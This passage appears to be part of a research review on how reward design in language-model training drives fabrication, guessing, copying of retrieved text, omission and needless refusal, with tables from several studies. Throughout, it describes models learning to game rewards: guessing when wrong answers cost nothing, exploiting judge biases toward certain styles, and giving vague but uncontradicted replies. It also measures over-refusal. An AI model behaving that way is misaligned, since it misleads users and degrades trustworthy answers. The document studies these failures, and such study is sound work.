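If a wrong answer costs c points, a guess earns p − (1 − p)c on average. That is more than zero only when

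p > c / (1 + c)

With a penalty of 1, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%, and with a penalty of 9 it is 90%.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this arithmetic to explain why models still fabricate after training. They argue that developers tune models to do well on tests, and that most tests reward guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". They want test instructions to state the confidence threshold and the matching penalty for wrong answers. (The paper gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) They add that letting a model search for documents doesn't remove the problem, since right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search fails.

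Overlap rewards are worse than right-or-wrong grading in this respect, because a wrong guess earns partial credit. If a wrong guess earns w and declining earns d, guessing pays when

p > (d − w) / (1 − w)

In the bridge example, w is 0.83 and d is 0.18, so the threshold is below zero. The model should guess even if it has no chance of being right.

The same reasoning helps explain why it is useful to mark outside knowledge. If a warning makes readers careful enough to cut the harm of an error from 3 to 1, an answer from memory becomes worth giving at 50% confidence instead of 75%. The benefit disappears if readers ignore the warning.

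Kalai and colleagues' argument is about what a perfect test-taker would do, but real training follows incentives less exactly. With group relative policy optimization, if the model never gets a question right, every answer scores zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The harm comes from questions it sometimes gets right. Suppose one of eight answers is a lucky guess, three are wrong and four are refusals. The lucky guess scores above the group's average, while the wrong answers and refusals score equally far below it. Training makes the lucky guess more likely, and the model may then guess more often on other questions too.

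### Copying another patient's report

A model may copy an irrelevant text even when it isn't rewarded for copying. In *When Retrieval Hurts*, Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues (2026) asked LLaVA-1.5, a general-purpose model that can read images, to write reports on 100 chest X-rays. It did so once with the X-ray alone, once with three reports on similar-looking X-rays of other patients added, and once with three deliberately mismatched reports added. Other patients' reports can show how radiologists write, but not what is wrong with the patient in the X-ray.

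| Reports supplied | Copied a finding | Copied eight words in a row (%) | Copied an unsupported finding | Clinical F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.201 |
| Similar X-rays | 0.91 | 95 | 0.76 | 0.402 |
| Mismatched | 1.00 | 100 | 0.98 | 0.043 |

Clinical F1 measures how well the model's findings agree with those in the radiologist's report. Giving the model similar reports doubled its score, but mismatched reports cut it to about a fifth of what the model achieved with the X-ray alone.

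The study counted a finding as copied whenever it appeared in both the output and a supplied report, so some matches could be coincidences. To estimate how many, the researchers compared reports written from the X-ray alone with reports the model hadn't seen. Unsupported findings matched by chance in only 18% of cases. The matching wording is even stronger evidence of copying. When the model was given similar reports, the longest run of copied words was typically 17 words, and the model attributed other patients' findings, such as a "large thyroid goiter" or a chest catheter, to the patient in the X-ray.

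Healthy patients were especially at risk. For 24 of the 28 X-rays without any labelled disease, the search returned at least one report that described a disease. A stricter similarity threshold wouldn't have helped, because the reports that misled the model came from X-rays just as similar to the patient's as the others were.

The study involved no reward training, so it can't show that rewards cause this behaviour. The model was also old and weak, and missed most of the real findings in every condition. But the study does show that a model can have a strong tendency to copy the nearest text before any reward training, and reinforcement learning usually strengthens behaviour that earns rewards.

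Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, looked for the source of this habit inside three small models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. They recorded the models' internal activity on relevant and irrelevant texts and took the average difference between the two. They then added or subtracted multiples of this difference to make a model rely more on its memory or on the text. A multiple of 3 was enough to make the models copy, and it worked at several places in the input. Making them answer from memory took a multiple of 30, which worked only when applied to the words of the competing answer in the text and often made the output less fluent.

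They conclude that copying is easier to induce than recall. Copying did take a smaller push, but the push worked less often. On one set of questions, the best settings restored the remembered answer in 66% and 74% of cases for the two larger models, but induced copying in only 34% and 46%. The prompt also told the models to copy an answer from the text if it contained one and never to say "don't know". The experiment therefore compares only two of the four responses, with instructions that favoured copying.

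### When retrieved documents fall short

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, studied what stronger models do when they are allowed to decline to answer. A text counts as sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible answer, whether or not that answer is true. People judged the retrieved texts for 115 difficult questions and found them sufficient for 63. The table gives percentages.

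| Model | Sufficient: declined | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: declined | Insufficient: wrong | Insufficient: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.6 | 14.3 | 50.0 | 40.4 | 9.6 |
| GPT-4o | 4.8 | 12.7 | 61.5 | 15.4 | 23.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.1 | 3.2 | 53.8 | 36.5 | 9.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4.8 | 17.5 | 73.1 | 19.2 | 7.7 |
| Gemma 27B | 3.2 | 25.4 | 55.8 | 34.6 | 9.6 |

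Needless refusals (first column) were rare, while wrong answers to questions the reference didn't cover were much more common. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused needlessly most often but still gave wrong answers to over a third of the uncovered questions, so a model that refuses more readily doesn't necessarily refuse when the reference lacks the answer. With only 52 uncovered questions, small differences between models may be due to chance.

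Models also declined to answer less often when given documents. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined 100% of questions without documents and 18.6% with them. Much of that drop is desirable, because the documents often contained the answer. But Joren and colleagues suspect that any text makes a model more confident, whether or not it helps answer the question.

Declining every question the text doesn't cover would also lose correct answers. On three larger collections, the leading models answered correctly in 35% to 62% of cases where the text was insufficient, according to the researchers' summary. Some of these answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, and in some cases the model that judged sufficiency had made a mistake. In other cases, the model could answer from memory, or it combined a fact from the text with one from memory. Allowing the model to answer from memory, with a label saying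 so, would keep these correct answers.

Joren and colleagues therefore trained a small separate program to predict errors from both the sufficiency of the text and the model's own confidence, and used its predictions to determine when the model should decline to answer. When the model did answer, it was correct up to 10 percentage points more often on some questions than with confidence alone, and equally often on others.

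### What training on answers alone does

In a small experiment in the same paper, Joren and colleagues tested what happens when every training question has an answer. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to imitate the reference answers to 2,000 questions, with retrieved documents in the prompt. In another version, they replaced 20% of the answers with "I don't know", choosing questions that the retrieved documents were insufficient to answer.

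| Training | Musique: right (%) | Declined (%) | Wrong (%) | HotpotQA: right (%) | Declined (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8 | 11.8 | 59.4 | 46.6 | 9.2 | 44.2 |
| Reference answers | 31.4 | 0 | 68.6 | 43.4 | 0 | 56.6 |
| 20% "I don't know" | 23.0 | 2.2 | 74.8 | 41.2 | 2.0 | 56.8 |

After training on reference answers alone, the model never declined to answer. This fits the argument about overlap rewards, although the model learned by imitation and not from a reward. More surprisingly, the model with "I don't know" in its training data also declined less often than the untrained model, possibly because the researchers kept whichever version of each model gave the most correct answers, which favours guessing. They also report unstable training.

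Reinforcement learning on mathematics provides similar evidence. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" when appropriate. They then tested the models on unanswerable problems, such as ones missing a necessary number. Such a problem resembles a question that the reference does not cover, with the problem itself as the source text. On one test set, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the unanswerable problems before training and only 8% afterwards. Refusals fell for all four models on all three test sets, in most cases to almost zero.

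*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on a wider range of questions. Its 20 datasets contain over 35,000 unanswerable questions, including some about a text that didn't contain the answer. A response counted as declining if it expressed real uncertainty or pointed out the problem, even if it also gave a partial answer. Another language model made these judgments and agreed with people 88% of the time.

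On average, the best model in the study declined 71% of the questions it should have. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning declined far fewer of these questions than the models they came from (46% against 66%, and 43% against 71%). They also answered more of the answerable questions correctly, so the training hadn't simply failed. Their written reasoning often expressed doubt, but they gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models can recognize internally that a problem has no solution and still fail to decline.

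We can't attribute that whole drop to rewards, because those two models had learned mainly by imitating the reasoning of other models. Kirichenko and colleagues compared versions of the Tülu models from before and after training with right-or-wrong rewards, and found that this stage lowered the average rate of declining to answer by only one or two points. On questions whose context lacked a key detail, the big drop had come earlier, when the models learned by imitation. The harm may depend on how long the reward training lasts and how many of its questions have answers.

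Needless refusals were again rare. On most datasets, nearly all the questions that models declined were unanswerable. Telling models when to decline also helped, without causing many more needless refusals. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these rates may no longer hold for the best models.

### Rewards for declining

If the problem is that training never rewards a refusal, one remedy is to add questions where refusing earns a reward. Song and colleagues replaced 10% of their training problems with unanswerable versions and gave 1 point for answering "I don't know" to those. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then declined 85% of the unanswerable problems in the collection where its refusal rate had fallen to 8%. On a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, its refusal rate rose from 9% to 99%.

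The second result may not show that the model generalized from mathematics to facts. All five tests with answerable questions were mathematical, so a model that had learned to decline every factual question would also have scored close to 100%, and nothing in the experiment rules this out.

Song and colleagues don't report needless refusals separately, but the change in accuracy on answerable problems is a rough indication. Accuracy mostly fell by 5 points or less, with drops of up to 10 points on one small set of competition problems. The rate of needless refusal could be higher than these drops suggest, since refusing a problem that the model would have got wrong doesn't lower its accuracy. Making half of the training problems unanswerable lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by about 10 points.

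The 2025 framework in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* rewarded refusals on every short question. A correct answer earned 1 point, a refusal 0.1 and a wrong answer 0. Guessing has a higher expected reward than refusing whenever the model's chance of being right is above 0.1, so the incentive to refuse is mild. But it has a large effect on questions the model never gets right, because a group of wrong answers and refusals no longer scores all zeros, and training favours the refusals. A quarter of the mathematical problems were unanswerable.

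| Qwen3-4B | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable factual questions: declined | 53.9 | 96.5 |
| Unanswerable mathematics: declined | 5.5 | 74.2 |
| TriviaQA: right | 33.7 | 45.4 |
| TriviaQA: wrong | 65.9 | 28.9 |
| SimpleQA: right | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| SimpleQA: wrong | 70.6 | 13.0 |

Here too, the tests of refusal contained only unanswerable questions. The other two sets, SimpleQA and TriviaQA, have answers, and their results suggest that the model lost few correct answers by refusing needlessly. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, its refusals rose from about 27% to 85%. For every 100 questions, it lost fewer than 1 correct answer and avoided almost 58 wrong ones. On TriviaQA, it declined about a quarter of the questions and still gave more correct answers than before. When it answered a SimpleQA question, it was right only about 12% of the time, which is the kind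 of guessing one would expect when wrong answers carry no penalty.

The learned caution was also fragile. In a separate test, the researchers left the instruction to say "I don't know" out of half of the training prompts and all of the test prompts, and the model declined none of the unanswerable questions. It had apparently learned to follow an instruction rather than to notice when it lacked an answer. The long questions that came with a source text probably didn't teach it to notice this either, because a language model wrote them under instructions to ask only what the text could fully answer.

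*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) bases the reward for declining on how hard each question is. It estimates the model's chance of answering correctly and sets the basic reward for declining at 1 minus that chance. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, declining has the higher expected reward whenever the chance is below 50%. A further adjustment lowers the reward for declining when the model declines too often across a batch of questions and raises it when the model declines too rarely.

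### An overlap reward that also checks coverage

Zhao and colleagues' method is the most relevant of these because it uses an overlap reward and teaches the model to judge whether its source text is sufficient. They took questions with known supporting passages and replaced those passages with irrelevant ones in about half the examples. If the model judged the text sufficient, it had to quote the supporting sentences and then answer. If not, it had to give its best answer from memory with a warning, which is the fourth response listed at the start of this section.

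The model earned 0.5 points for following a format and 1 more for choosing the right format. If it correctly chose to quote, it also earned points for ROUGE-L overlap with the known supporting sentences and the reference answer. The table compares ways of training Qwen3-4B. "Covered" is the percentage of covered questions that the model answered correctly, and "uncovered" is the percentage of uncovered questions where it declined or gave a warning. Another model judged both.

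| Training | QASPER: covered | QASPER: uncovered | HotpotQA: covered | HotpotQA: uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.8 | 42.2 | 89.5 | 60.8 |
| Imitation on the same data | 62.3 | 67.3 | 84.1 | 44.1 |
| ARENA | 73.5 | 20.7 | 90.5 | 38.7 |
| TrustAlign | 36.8 | 61.0 | 11.5 | 96.6 |
| GRACE | 74.3 | 74.9 | 91.6 | 66.2 |

Training with ARENA, a reinforcement-learning method whose reward does not account for missing evidence, made the model decline far fewer uncovered questions than before. TrustAlign, which uses preference pairs, had the opposite problem on HotpotQA. The model declined almost all the uncovered questions, so it would have ranked first on a test with only those, but it answered only 11.5% of the covered questions correctly.

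GRACE did well both on questions the reference covers and on questions it doesn't, so a model trained with an overlap reward can still learn to decline if another part of the reward addresses coverage. Its advantage over the untrained model is large on QASPER, a set of questions about scientific papers, but only 5 points on HotpotQA. The researchers trained on examples built much like the test questions and ran each experiment once.

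The reward still favours answering. Let q be the model's estimate that the text is sufficient, and let k be the points that it expects for overlap. Quoting earns 0.5 + q(1 + k) on average and the warning earns 0.5 + (1 − q), so quoting is better when

q > 1 / (2 + k)

If k is 1, the model should treat the text as sufficient even when it thinks the chance of that is only 35%. This may help explain why it still answered a third of the uncovered HotpotQA questions without a warning. The reward also ignores whether the marked answer from memory is correct, so it teaches the model to give the warning but not to make the answer that follows useful.

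### One question with three source texts

These experiments show that training can make a model decline more or less often, but they don't isolate the effect of the reward, because ARENA, TrustAlign and GRACE also differ in their training data and methods. No one seems to have trained the same model once with an overlap reward and once with a support reward, then compared how the two versions handle questions that the source text doesn't cover.

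A fair comparison could use the same questions with three versions of each source text: one with the full answer, one with half of it, and one with the relevant sentences removed. For "When did the bridge close, and when will it reopen?", the second version would include only the closing date. The best response would give that date and say that the reopening date isn't in the text. The second version matters because real documents often answer only part of a question, and a model then has to do more than choose between answering and declining.

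Researchers would train copies of one model with each reward, first on covered questions only and then on a mixture of all three kinds. Half of the questions should be about well-known facts and half about invented ones, so that correct answers without support in the text would show whether the model was using its memory. People would sort the responses into irrelevant copies, unmarked guesses, refusals and marked outside knowledge, and count refusals on the covered questions as needless. The researchers should repeat the test without any instruction to decline, since most users won't write one.

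If the argument about overlap is right, then after training only on covered questions, the overlap-trained model should guess on uncovered ones, and the support-trained model should copy irrelevant passages or decline to answer too often. If training on a mixture of covered and uncovered questions removes most of this difference, the choice of training questions matters more than the choice of reward. If the support-trained model still copies irrelevant passages after training on the mixture, its reward also needs to depend on whether the response answers the question.

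## Rewards designed to keep answers both supported and useful

A model rewarded only for support can easily score well by copying, leaving things out or declining to answer. Researchers have tried to design rewards that block these strategies. Whether they can succeed depends on why support and usefulness conflict.

Requiring answers to be supported can't fully explain why they become less useful, since many answers are both supported and useful, including most of the entailed answers in Worledge and colleagues' study. But a model with patchy knowledge may be unable to distinguish its true claims from its false ones, in which case it can only remove the false ones by removing true ones too. A reward can therefore be judged by how much true and useful content the model loses for each fabrication it avoids. If a better reward reduces that loss for the same model, the cruder reward caused at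 least part of it.

### Adding scores or multiplying them

An obvious remedy is to score usefulness as well as support. The result then depends heavily on whether the training program adds or multiplies the two scores. Suppose someone asks why the council closed the Mill Road bridge, and two judges score each reply from 0 to 1.

| Reply | Supported | Answers the question | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
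| "Engineers found cracks in two of its supports" | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| "There was a problem with the bridge" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "A lorry hit one of its supports" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "A lorry hit the town hall" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The empty but true reply scores zero under the product but half the maximum under the sum. If the model never writes the good reply, the other three replies average 0.67 under the sum. The empty reply scores above that average, so training makes it more likely. Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem, because a lower weight on support favours the reply that invents the lorry.

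One drawback of the product is that, without the good reply, all three products are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. A product also magnifies the judges' mistakes. If each judge independently gives a zero to one good reply in ten, about 19% of good replies lose their whole reward.

Neither method discourages copying in general. A usefulness score blocks only the copying of irrelevant passages. The article's sentence about the bridge answers the question, so a response that copied it would get full marks from both judges.

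### A sum of precision, detail and relevance

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* uses a sum. If an answer makes T claims and a web search supports F of them, the reward is

R = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μJ

where J is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. The first term measures precision, the second detail, and the third relevance and general quality. The researchers added 1 to T to avoid dividing by zero, but this also makes very short answers less attractive. A single true claim earns 0.5 for precision, while nine true claims earn 0.9.

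An early experiment showed why the reward needed a relevance term. When a model was asked who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details weren't readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was precise and detailed but contained almost nothing about Wildes.

Adding the detail term without the relevance term made this problem worse. Precision rose from 45.0% to 74.5%, the highest of any version tested, and supported claims rose from 23.5 to 38.3 per answer. But the answers won only 36.9% of comparisons with the original model's answers, the lowest rate of any version. The researchers chose a version with the relevance term and no detail term as their main model. A small weight on detail (λ = 0.01) produced 13% more supported claims than that model but lowered precision by one point and win rate by 2.6 points.

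The relevance term has a small weight, with μ set to 0.1. An answer with twenty true but irrelevant claims would score 0.95, while a relevant answer with ten true and ten false claims would score 0.58 even if the judge preferred it. The term probably worked because training compares several answers to the same question. When these have similar precision, 0.1 points can determine which ones score above the average.

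This reward keeps a model from refusing every question, but it also discourages the model from refusing when it should. A refusal makes no claims, so it scores at most 0.1, if the judge prefers it. A guess that makes one claim with probability p of being right scores p/2 on average. In the main version of the reward, guessing therefore scores higher on average than refusing whenever p is above 0.2.

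*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a checklist of facts with a preference score, a format score and a penalty for excessive length. A length penalty discourages padding, but it also adds to the incentive to omit information.

### One point for an answer without contradictions

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, replaced the continuous score with an all-or-nothing one. Before training, they collected up to ten web pages for each of a set of real requests from chatbot users. For every answer the model writes, a program picks the eight most relevant extracts from those pages. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, then checks the whole answer against these extracts and gives a reward of 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any.

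This rule is looser than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract describes a reward for entirely correct answers, but the rule doesn't penalize claims that the extracts don't mention. This lets the model draw sound inferences without losing points, since they don't contradict the source. But the same rule would work badly for summaries if the checker saw only the article. "Mill Road bridge shut for six months" contradicts nothing in the article about the bridge, so it would earn full marks. The method needs enough evidence to contradict false claims.

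The tests of long answers were stricter than the reward because they counted every claim the evidence didn't support as a fabrication. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. The first two columns give the percentage of fabricated claims in long answers, and the next two give the percentage of short questions answered wrongly. In AlpacaEval, a language model judges the quality of answers to a set of open-ended requests.

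| Training | Biography | WildHallucination | PopQA | GPQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 47.6 | 71.2 | 50.0 | 54.7 |
| Preference pairs | 66.9 | 39.8 | 65.2 | 49.1 | 53.0 |
| Continuous (VeriScore) | 51.7 | 29.5 | 43.6 | 41.1 | 42.2 |
| All or nothing | 45.8 | 29.2 | 26.8 | 28.3 | 53.9 |

The all-or-nothing reward did better than the continuous reward in every column. Chen and colleagues present the drop from 76.2% to 45.8% as their result for long answers, but it comes from the biographies alone. On WildHallucination, the two rewards performed almost equally well. On short questions, the all-or-nothing reward cut the average error rate from 60.6% to 27.6%, while the continuous reward cut it to 42.3%.

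The two rewards differ most in their effect on general quality. The AlpacaEval score fell by 1.4% relative to the original with the all-or-nothing reward and by 22.8% with the continuous one. The gap was narrower with the smaller Qwen3-4B, whose score rose by 3.1% with the all-or-nothing reward and fell by 7.9% with the continuous one.

The experiment may make the all-or-nothing reward look better than it is. Chen and colleagues describe the continuous reward in the comparison as VeriScore without a separate relevance term, and *Learning to Reason for Factuality* had already found that answers get worse without that term. The comparison therefore shows that the all-or-nothing reward beats a crude continuous reward, but not that it beats the best one available.

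Chen and colleagues also stopped training if the score on any general benchmark fell by more than 10%. This rule helped keep losses small on the same benchmarks they use to report that the models kept their general ability. The VeriScore model's score on AlpacaEval fell by more than twice that limit, so the rule either didn't apply to that model or took effect too late.

### Why an all-or-nothing score might do less damage

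The KL penalty may explain this. Under this penalty, the best policy weights each output's original probability by exp(r / β), where r is the reward. Every answer that passes has a reward of 1, so training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. If one passing answer was twice as likely as another before training, it stays twice as likely. The reward therefore does not favor changes in style, structure or wording beyond those needed to pass.

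A continuous reward distinguishes even between good answers. Suppose the checker finds support for 95% of the claims in one answer and 90% in another, only because it handles the first answer's phrasing better. With β at 0.001, the value used for Qwen3-8B, the best policy would multiply the odds of the first against the second by exp(50), which is more than a billion billion. Real training stops long before reaching that policy, but it moves the model toward it. Chen and colleagues found that the model trained with VeriScore wrote vaguer, higher-level text than the model trained with the all-or-nothing reward.

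They also tested three designs between the two:

- a threshold that gave 1 point when VeriScore was above 0.5
- the share of claims that the evidence didn't contradict
- a rating of the whole answer from 0 to 10

All three worked less well. The threshold still left the model sensitive to style, and the rating encouraged it to exploit the checker's bias toward certain styles. When the reward was the share of uncontradicted claims, the model added true statements that were less relevant to the request. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reward must both judge the whole answer and give a yes-or-no score. That seems plausible, though a threshold of 0.5 is a weak test of the yes-or-no part, because an answer could pass with many false claims.

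An all-or-nothing score creates a strong incentive to be brief. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of passing, an answer with 5 claims passes 77% of the time and one with 20 claims passes 36% of the time. The expected share of correct claims is 95% for both, so a reward based on that share doesn't favor the shorter answer.

When the KL penalty was too weak (β = 0.001), the bias led the model to write short, uninformative answers that won fewer comparisons on AlpacaEval. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. The main run with Qwen3-8B also used 0.001, so the safe value probably depends on the model and on when training stops.

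### What the model gave up

Chen and colleagues counted claims as well as measuring length. In the biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The model therefore omitted mostly false claims, about 16 per biography, and lost about 0.2 correct ones. On AlpacaEval, its answers also got shorter, but its win rate, not corrected for length, barely changed, from 59.4% to 59.3%.

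These counts are the study's best evidence that answers can become better supported without losing much of their usefulness. The original model could evidently distinguish many of its doubtful claims from its solid ones, but its training hadn't rewarded leaving the doubtful ones out. The new answers were still far from reliable, with more than a third of their claims unsupported.

On short questions, the model improved mainly by declining to answer. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns 1 point, the same as a correct answer. A guess earns less on average unless it is certain to pass. Kalai and colleagues recommend penalizing wrong guesses so that answering scores higher than declining above a set confidence level, but this reward has no such level. Only the KL penalty keeps the model from refusing every question, by preserving the original model's balance between correct answers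 and refusals.

That protection worked fairly well. The trained model declined to answer 55.2% of PopQA questions, which ask for facts about people and things, and 27.5% of GPQA questions, which are multiple-choice. The published rates imply the following changes per 100 questions.

| Questions | Wrong answers avoided | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 44.4 | about 2.4 |
| GPQA | 21.7 | about 4.7 |

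Withholding answers did more harm on GPQA, where the original model was right about half the time, so more of the withheld answers would have been correct. The model could still produce correct answers after training, since its accuracy on both sets was slightly higher than before when Chen and colleagues told it to make its best guess. The refusal test included an instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain, so it doesn't show how often the model would decline without that instruction.

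When Chen and colleagues used a language model's rating of overall quality as the only reward, the average share of fabricated claims in long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the rating by only 0.1 on a 10-point scale.

### Multiplying legibility, substance and correctness

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained Gemma-3-12B-IT to repair its own answers. Probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal activity, mark the claims that are probably false. In a separate exchange, the model decides whether to keep, retract or correct each marked claim, and writes a short text that does so. The reward for that text is

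R = legibility × substance × correctness

The original model judges whether the text is readable and on topic. Another probe estimates the probability that a repair properly fixes the error. The probes were trained on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web. Scoring a repair with the probes costs about one ninetieth as much as asking Gemini.

Because the reward is a product, a correct statement that is off topic earns little or nothing. But the reward may still allow a mild form of omission. Retracting a claim only requires the model to recognize the error, while correcting it also requires the right fact. Since either can earn full marks, the model may learn to retract claims it could have corrected.

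The whole system reduced fabrication by 58%, and the model kept its performance on standard benchmarks. But only 10 of the 58 points came from the model fabricating less in its first attempt. Another 13 came from the repairs themselves, and 35 came from inserting them while the answer was still being written, which made later errors less likely. The result also relied on sampling 32 repairs and keeping the best.

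When Prasad and colleagues stopped inserting repairs into the unfinished answer, the reduction was 31%. The untrained model achieved about the same reduction when it had the probes and inserted its repairs. So a good part of the 58% reduction comes from monitoring the model as it writes and would occur without any reward.

### Overlap with a reference, minus a risk of fabrication

Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, kept a reference-overlap reward and subtracted a penalty:

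R = α × F1 − λ × H

F1 is the token-level F1 score against the reference answer. H is a risk score between 0 and 1 that a small network computes from the strength of selected signals inside the model. Three copies of the model were trained with this shared reward, one to rewrite the question, one to select documents and one to write the answer.

Jia and colleagues use the example of a question about when the Eiffel Tower was completed. A good answer gives the year 1889, which is in the evidence. Another answer adds the construction time and the number of iron parts and rivets, which the evidence doesn't mention. They argue that an overlap reward barely penalizes such additions, but that depends on the formula. If the reference answer is the short sentence with the year, the short answer has an F1 of 1.0 and the long one 0.41, because its 20 extra words match nothing in the reference.

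F1 does much less to discourage a wrong detail of the same length, such as a wrong date, so a penalty for fabrication could help most with those errors.

It's less clear that the risk score detects missing support. Jia and colleagues trained the scoring network on pairs of true and false answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, so it learned to recognize whether an answer is true rather than whether the reference text supports it. Even a perfect truth detector wouldn't flag the extra details about the tower if they are true. On new pairs, the network had an AUROC of 76%, meaning it would rate a random false answer as riskier than a random true one about 76% of the time.

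The results were still better than those of MMOA-RAG, a similar system trained with an F1-based reward. On RAGTruth, the share of answers with unsupported claims fell from 31.98% to 21.24% for Qwen3-8B, and by 5.62 and 3.34 points for two Llama models. Recall of the reference answers rose for all three models, so the drop probably didn't come just from saying less. For Qwen3-8B, removing the penalty lowered average F1 by 2.59 points, which suggests that the penalty also helps the model find the right answer. The system may differ from MMOA-RAG in other ways, so the penalty may not account for the whole drop in fabrication.

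This design blocks blanket refusal, because a refusal shares few words with most reference answers. But it can still reward guesses on questions that the documents don't answer. In the earlier example about when the bridge will reopen, a wrong guess had an F1 of 0.83 and the refusal had 0.18. With α at 1, the guess gets a higher reward unless its risk penalty exceeds the refusal's by at least 0.65 points. The penalty also doesn't discourage copying, which may even be the easiest way to match a reference answer taken from the documents.

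### Credit for detail that survives

Image descriptions are a good way to test for omission because researchers can list what an image contains. In *SARGO*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reduce the credit for accuracy whenever a description loses correct detail. They compare each new description with one from the original model. If the original names eight objects correctly and the new one only six, the new one loses a quarter of its accuracy credit.

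The full reward also includes a separate score for lost or added objects and multiplies the result by a factor for length and variety. Suppose an image contains ten listed objects, the original description named eight of them, and length and variety get full marks. The published formulas then give these rewards.

| New description | Reward |
|---|---|
| 8 correct objects, 1 invented | 0.56 |
| 7 correct, none invented | 0.51 |
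| 6 correct, none invented | 0.44 |
| 8 correct, none invented | 0.65 |
| 9 correct, none invented | 0.82 |

Removing the invented object raises the reward if all the correct ones stay, but losing even one of them makes the description score lower than if it had kept the error. This keeps a model from omitting listed objects, though it could still leave out colours, positions and actions, which aren't on the list. The length factor offers little protection because it only applies when a description is shorter than 35% of the original.

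The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-4B on AMBER, a test of image descriptions. SymMPO is an earlier method that uses preference pairs.

| Training | Descriptions with a fabrication (%) | Objects mentioned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 74.2 |
| SymMPO | 36.5 | 66.9 |
| Same reward, ordinary GRPO | 46.4 | 71.5 |
| SARGO | 36.7 | 76.2 |

SymMPO and SARGO fabricated about equally often, but SymMPO's descriptions mentioned fewer objects than the original model's, while SARGO's mentioned more. So SymMPO's loss of detail wasn't necessary to reach this level of accuracy.

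The reward explains only part of the improvement, however. With ordinary group relative policy optimization, the same reward reduced fabrication less than SARGO did, and descriptions still lost some detail. When a description scores badly, SARGO lowers the probability of poorly supported words more than that of well-supported ones. Ordinary training lowers them all alike, so it also penalizes correct details that appear in the same description as an error.

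### A benchmark that disqualifies empty answers

FACTS Grounding applies a similar principle to evaluating finished models. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced it with 1,719 examples, each containing a document, a request and an instruction about how to answer. The model must base its reply on the document alone. Judge models check whether the reply adequately addresses the request and whether the document supports every claim that needs support. The reply counts as accurate only if it passes both checks.

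Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, give examples of replies that fail the first check. One reply to a question about why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter said only that the company had faced challenges that affected its revenue. Without the check, this would count as a perfectly accurate answer. The check is lenient, though. In the original version, described in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), all three judges had to agree to disqualify a reply, so the check removed only the worst replies.

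The second version uses the same requests with newer judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Its December 2025 results are already old, but they show that newer models weren't always better at this task.

| Model | Accurate replies (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 |
| o3 | 36.2 |

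Gemini 3 Pro answered more factual questions correctly from memory than Gemini 2.5 Pro (76.4% against 63.2%) but did worse here, so knowing more evidently doesn't make a model better at basing its answers only on a given document.

The scores also depend on how strict the judges are. On 320 replies that people had rated, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 83% of the supported ones and GPT-5 only 73%. If those rates held in general, a model that never wrote an unsupported claim would average about 78%, so the best models may be closer to the highest achievable score than they seem. The published figures also imply that Gemini caught only about half of the unsupported replies and GPT-5 about two thirds. These judges would make a poor reward, since training would penalize many good answers and reward many bad ones.

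### The missing measurements of copying

None of the five training experiments described here shows whether a better reward avoids copying. Four of them gave the model no text to copy from, so coverage and density can't be measured. Chen and colleagues, *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, and Prasad and colleagues had the model answer from memory, with Chen and colleagues showing the web pages only to the checker. Li and colleagues used images. These four experiments provide evidence only about omission and refusal.

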